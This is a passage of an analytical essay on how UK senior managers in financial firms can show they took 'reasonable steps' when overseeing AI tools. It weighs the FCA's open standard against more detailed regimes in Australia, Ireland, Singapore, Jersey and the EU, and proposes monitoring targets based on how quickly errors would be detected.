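An unclear standard is most unfair when doubt about what it requires counts against the person being judged. Under the duty of responsibility, much of that doubt counts against the regulator, which has to identify a step that a competent manager would have taken at the time. If competent managers were checking anything from 100 to 500 messages, the FCA would struggle to show that 100 was too few. The complaint that the standard is too unclear to be fair would be much stronger if Parliament had kept the presumption of responsibility, which would have required managers to prove that they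 had taken reasonable steps.

However, even a manager who wins a case can spend years under investigation, during which other firms may be reluctant to hire them. The 30% discount for settling early also gives managers with a credible defence a reason to settle rather than contest the case, and each settlement leaves the Tribunal with one less chance to clarify the standard. No senior manager has yet faced a sanction over an AI tool, so the managers in the first few cases will have had no precedents to follow.

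The public also has an interest in keeping managers personally liable. According to A&O Shearman, the Mills Review suggested that, in a technological arms race, personal accountability could stop firms from pursuing growth regardless of the consequences and treating fines as a business expense. This supports keeping the liability but not leaving it vague, because a manager who knows what is required has at least as much reason to do it as one who is unsure.

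### Whether managers avoid useful tools

The evidence for reluctance comes mainly from firms themselves. The FCA's September 2025 statement says many firms reported that their AI trials often showed technical merit but went no further because of concerns such as regulatory uncertainty and skills shortages. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables said that risk functions remained cautious and that this might delay deployment, but they disagreed about whether the caution was excessive. The Bank said the caution could come from a lack of expertise or a wish to be able to demonstrate compliance comprehensively.

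If the reluctance is real, it harms customers. Suppose the lender's hardship tool is ready and would cut the wait for a call from nine days to two, but the chief operations officer delays it for six months for fear of the FCA. The lender receives about 550 messages a week from bereaved and seriously ill borrowers, so around 14,000 of them would wait a week longer than necessary for a call.

Adoption figures make it unlikely that firms are generally reluctant to use AI. In the 2026 survey 86% of firms used it, and the share had risen in each survey since 2022 under the same open standard. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a different survey from early 2025, in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, against 16% across the economy. The levels differ partly because larger firms adopt AI much more often, and probably also because the surveys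 reached different kinds of firm. But the early 2025 survey compares sectors on the same basis, so it does show finance ahead of the wider economy.

A narrower version of the claim still holds, since few firms expect to let agents make high-impact decisions soon. The totals also reveal little about smaller firms because, according to Lewis Silkin, the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of the highly material ones. If a small lender had shelved its hardship tool, the totals would hardly change.

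Even this does not show that unclear accountability is the cause. Firms may keep agents away from payments because the agents make mistakes, or because no one on staff can supervise them. "Regulatory uncertainty" could also refer to data protection or outsourcing rules. To find out, the FCA could ask firms which project they last abandoned, who stopped it and what that person wanted to know. Guidance on reasonable steps would help if the answers were mostly about senior managers' liability. If they were mostly about error rates, firms would be showing the caution the regime is meant to produce.

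### Why the regulators prefer an open standard

In its response to the committee, the FCA said that AI was unique in the change it was driving. "That's why our approach has steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance", it wrote, as quoted by Computer Weekly.

A detailed rule on model validation could have become outdated. If the regulators had required firms in 2022 to understand the inner workings of every AI tool, a lender could hardly have used a language model to sort messages, however well it tested the results. Participants in the Bank's roundtables now think the emphasis should move to testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do.

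Numerical rules have a further problem, which is that the right number depends on the firm. Suppose the FCA told every firm to check 1% of its AI outputs, and that 0.2% of those outputs were seriously wrong. The results would be:

| Outputs a week | Checks required | Chance of finding a serious error | Staff time at five minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 5 | 1% | 25 minutes |
| 10,000 | 100 | 18% | 8 hours |
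| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | Almost 100% | 833 hours |

The small firm would comply without learning anything, while the large one would spend hundreds of hours on unnecessary checks. A manager at the small firm might also stop at five because that is all the rule required. Reid's register of 85 risks, copied from a consultant's template, is typical of minimal compliance.

Linklaters add that new AI standards would overlap with the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime, and that firms would effectively have to treat guidelines as rules. Compliance departments do tend to treat guidelines this way, which slightly weakens the FCA's position, because they will also treat the October examples as rules, although the FCA wrote them as illustrations.

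Not everyone in the industry has asked for more. UK Finance's *Response to the Treasury Committee call for evidence on AI* (April 2025) supported an approach based on guidance and outcomes, led by the existing authorities. Some members of TheCityUK wanted non-binding examples for particular uses of AI, while others said that any clarification should address clearly defined problems supported by evidence. Travers Smith's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that over-regulation now could stifle innovation and that the UK should "hold its nerve", though it accepts that governance gets harder as people's role shrinks to approving what AI does.

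The argument from speed is good against rules that take two years to change, but much weaker against guidance, which the FCA can revise whenever it likes. It has already promised to revise the October examples. Health and safety law has combined a general duty with detailed codes for decades. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to do what is "reasonably practicable", and approved codes of practice describe ways to do it for particular hazards. An employer may use another method, but if prosecuted must show that it still complied with the law. A similar code would give managers more certainty than an illustration, but it would put a heavier burden on anyone who departed from it.

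### The FCA's response and the Mills Review

Parliament published the responses of the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA on 16 April 2026. Wiles (2026), in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, reports that all three rejected the committee's description of their approach. They said existing frameworks applied to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the FCA pointed to its 2024 AI Update, which set out how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime apply. The Bank said the PRA had made AI adoption one of its supervisory priorities for 2026.

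The FCA also agreed to share examples of good and poor practice, which was less than the committee had asked for. Examples show what individual firms did, but they don't define how much assurance is enough, as guidance would.

The Mills Review, published in July, concluded that the framework remained fit for purpose. A&O Shearman report that no firm told the review that the senior managers' accountability model should change. Many firms were considering how to keep complying as their use of AI evolved, and the review said clearer guidance could give firms more confidence to adopt new uses. It recommended that the FCA clarify how senior managers demonstrate reasonable steps, and that it assess when increasing AI autonomy might require further changes to the regime.

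The Paypers reports that the FCA is building six of the review's seven recommendations into its current work, focusing on testing, assurance and monitoring rather than further consultation. The exception is a new public-interest tool to help consumers with their finances, so the recommendation about reasonable steps appears to be among the six. If so, the FCA is close to accepting that the standard is right but not explained well enough. Without a consultation, though, managers will have fewer formal opportunities to say which parts they find unclear.

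### Whether the October examples answered the committee

The FCA published its examples ten weeks before the committee's deadline, and lawyers disagreed about how much the examples had settled. The clearest critic, David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said the findings shed little light on regulatory expectations (Rundle, 2026, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). The article's headline refers to a "senior management accountability gap".

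Others were more satisfied. Lewis Silkin considers the examples a clear indication of the FCA's supervisory thinking, and an article on Legal 500 calls them invaluable guidance. Mondaq takes the middle view that the examples largely "reinforce, rather than revolutionise" the existing approach.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because a manager can know which subjects a supervisor will raise without knowing which answers will be good enough. A chief operations officer who has read the examples knows that the FCA will ask whether governance was in place before launch, whether anyone tested the vendor's assurances and whether human review is more than a formality.

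Rundle's criticism is persuasive on the level of assurance. The National Law Review summarises the passage on senior managers as saying that they should take reasonable steps to understand and mitigate AI risks in their areas, and seek information and expertise where needed. This gives managers little indication of what counts as reasonable steps. The FCA's guidance on AI agents, published six days after Rundle's article, is more concrete about what firms must understand, but it does not specify how much testing would demonstrate that understanding.

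Mondaq infers that the FCA is likely to expect more as a tool becomes more autonomous and the firm depends on it more. The chief operations officer still has to decide how much testing the hardship tool needs.

### Australia and Ireland

Two countries with similar accountability regimes give more detail on what reasonable steps are in general. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023 has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Under section 22, taking reasonable steps includes having appropriate governance, control and risk management, safeguards against inappropriate delegation, and procedures for identifying and fixing problems. It also includes responding appropriately to actual or suspected non-compliance.

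Most of these also appear in the FCA's enforcement guidance, but in a list of 18 unranked considerations. An Australian manager can see from the statute itself that all of them are part of the test. Under that statute, Reid would have known that a good approval process could not make up for ignoring a suspected breach. But the Act does not mention AI, and "appropriate" leaves open how much is enough, just as "reasonable" does.

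Ireland's regime has a similar duty of responsibility, in force since July 2024, and the Central Bank of Ireland issued guidance on it in November 2023. The guidance covers matters such as the circumstances at the time, what the person knew or should have known, and how they oversaw delegated work. UK managers would find it familiar but learn little from it about AI. It is mainly useful as evidence that another regulator with much the same test also left the details to judgement.

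### Singapore and Jersey

Singapore and Jersey have instead written specifically about AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. Under the proposal, financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. They would then apply controls in proportion to that rating, for areas such as data, fairness, testing, human oversight and changes.

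The separate rating for reliance would be useful to a UK consumer lender, which is outside SS1/23 and has no official method for ranking its tools. The lender relies almost completely on its hardship tool for the 8,000 messages that nobody else reads. The rating would show this reliance, which might otherwise be overlooked because the tool only chooses between two routes.

Jersey is a Crown Dependency with its own financial regulator, the Jersey Financial Services Commission. The regulator's *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey’s financial services sector* (July 2026) creates no new requirements. It includes a "materiality ladder" that lists factors such as customer impact, autonomy, data sensitivity and how easily the firm can correct or stop the tool, and suggests controls for each level. Even a low-impact tool should have an owner, an entry in a register, a test before use and a periodic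 review. A medium-impact tool informs decisions but does not determine material outcomes without meaningful human review. At full release, the hardship tool does determine who reaches a trained person, so it would presumably rank above medium impact.

The Jersey guidance also lists what the register should record for each material use: what the tool is for, the type of AI, its main data inputs, who oversees it and how risky it is. A manager at a UK lender could fill in those five entries in an afternoon, and would quickly find out if nobody knew who was responsible for oversight.

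Some of its five scenarios show what goes wrong as well as what works. In one, a tool that checks new customers' documents for warning signs stops working, and the firm keeps accepting customers. Suggested remedies include pausing the process or having staff review the documents by hand.

More detailed guidance can also create new difficulties. Jersey's guidance says firms need not understand every technical detail of a model but should be able to describe the main factors that drove an outcome. This is reasonable for a credit score but much harder for a language model, whose explanations of its output may not reflect how it was produced. The guidance asks for explanations only "to a reasonable degree", which brings back the judgement that the detail was meant to reduce. It is also addressed to firms and does not say when a manager becomes personally culpable.

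### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most prescriptive of these regimes. It can apply to a UK firm when the firm's use of an AI tool's output in the EU affects people there. Article 26 sets duties for "deployers", the organisations that use high-risk AI systems. They must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. They must also keep its logs for at least six months and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Banks and other regulated financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with existing governance rules under EU financial law.

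These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Under the proposal, they would start by 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so a lender with EU borrowers should check the date in the current text.

A manager would learn from the Act that a reviewer needs the authority to intervene and that logs must be kept for at least six months. The UK texts set no period specifically for AI tools. But six months would be a poor guide for a UK senior manager, because the FCA has six years to begin proceedings after it learns of misconduct. A lender that deleted its logs after seven months could comply with Article 26 and still leave its chief operations officer without the records to show that they took reasonable steps.

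The Act's detailed duties also depend on a tool's category. A tool that assesses a person's creditworthiness is high-risk. The hardship tool, which decides whether a bereaved borrower speaks to a trained person, probably isn't, unless it also evaluates whether the borrower can repay. Article 26 might therefore not apply to it at all, although the UK's vaguer standard plainly does.

The Bank of England reports that participants in its roundtables said divergent approaches in the UK, the US and the EU raised compliance costs and slowed adoption for firms that work in several countries. A UK rulebook that differed from all the others would add to these costs and delays.

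### What would help a manager such as Shah

Shah could not have learned from any of these regimes how many messages to reread. The FCA could give more specific guidance, without fixing a percentage, by saying how quickly a firm's checks should find a fault. For a tool whose mistakes are inconvenient but easy to correct, it might say that monitoring should have a 95% chance of finding an error within four weeks if 1% of outputs are wrong. That requires about 75 random checks a week, whatever the size of the firm, so Shah's 100 would have met the standard.

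The FCA might set the error rate at 0.25%, roughly the rate in Shah's case, for a tool whose mistakes could put someone in danger. Random checks would then have to cover about 300 messages a week, which would take about 25 hours of staff time. Shah would have known before launch that 100 was too few, and could have hired more reviewers, targeted the checks at messages more likely to contain errors, or kept borrowers who mentioned abuse away from the tool.

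The FCA would have to defend those numbers, and some would turn out to be wrong. Managers would also lose some of the protection of a vague standard, since it is easier to prove that someone missed a target than that they acted unreasonably. But managers could read the target in advance, which would address the fairness concern, and the FCA could change it as the tools improved.
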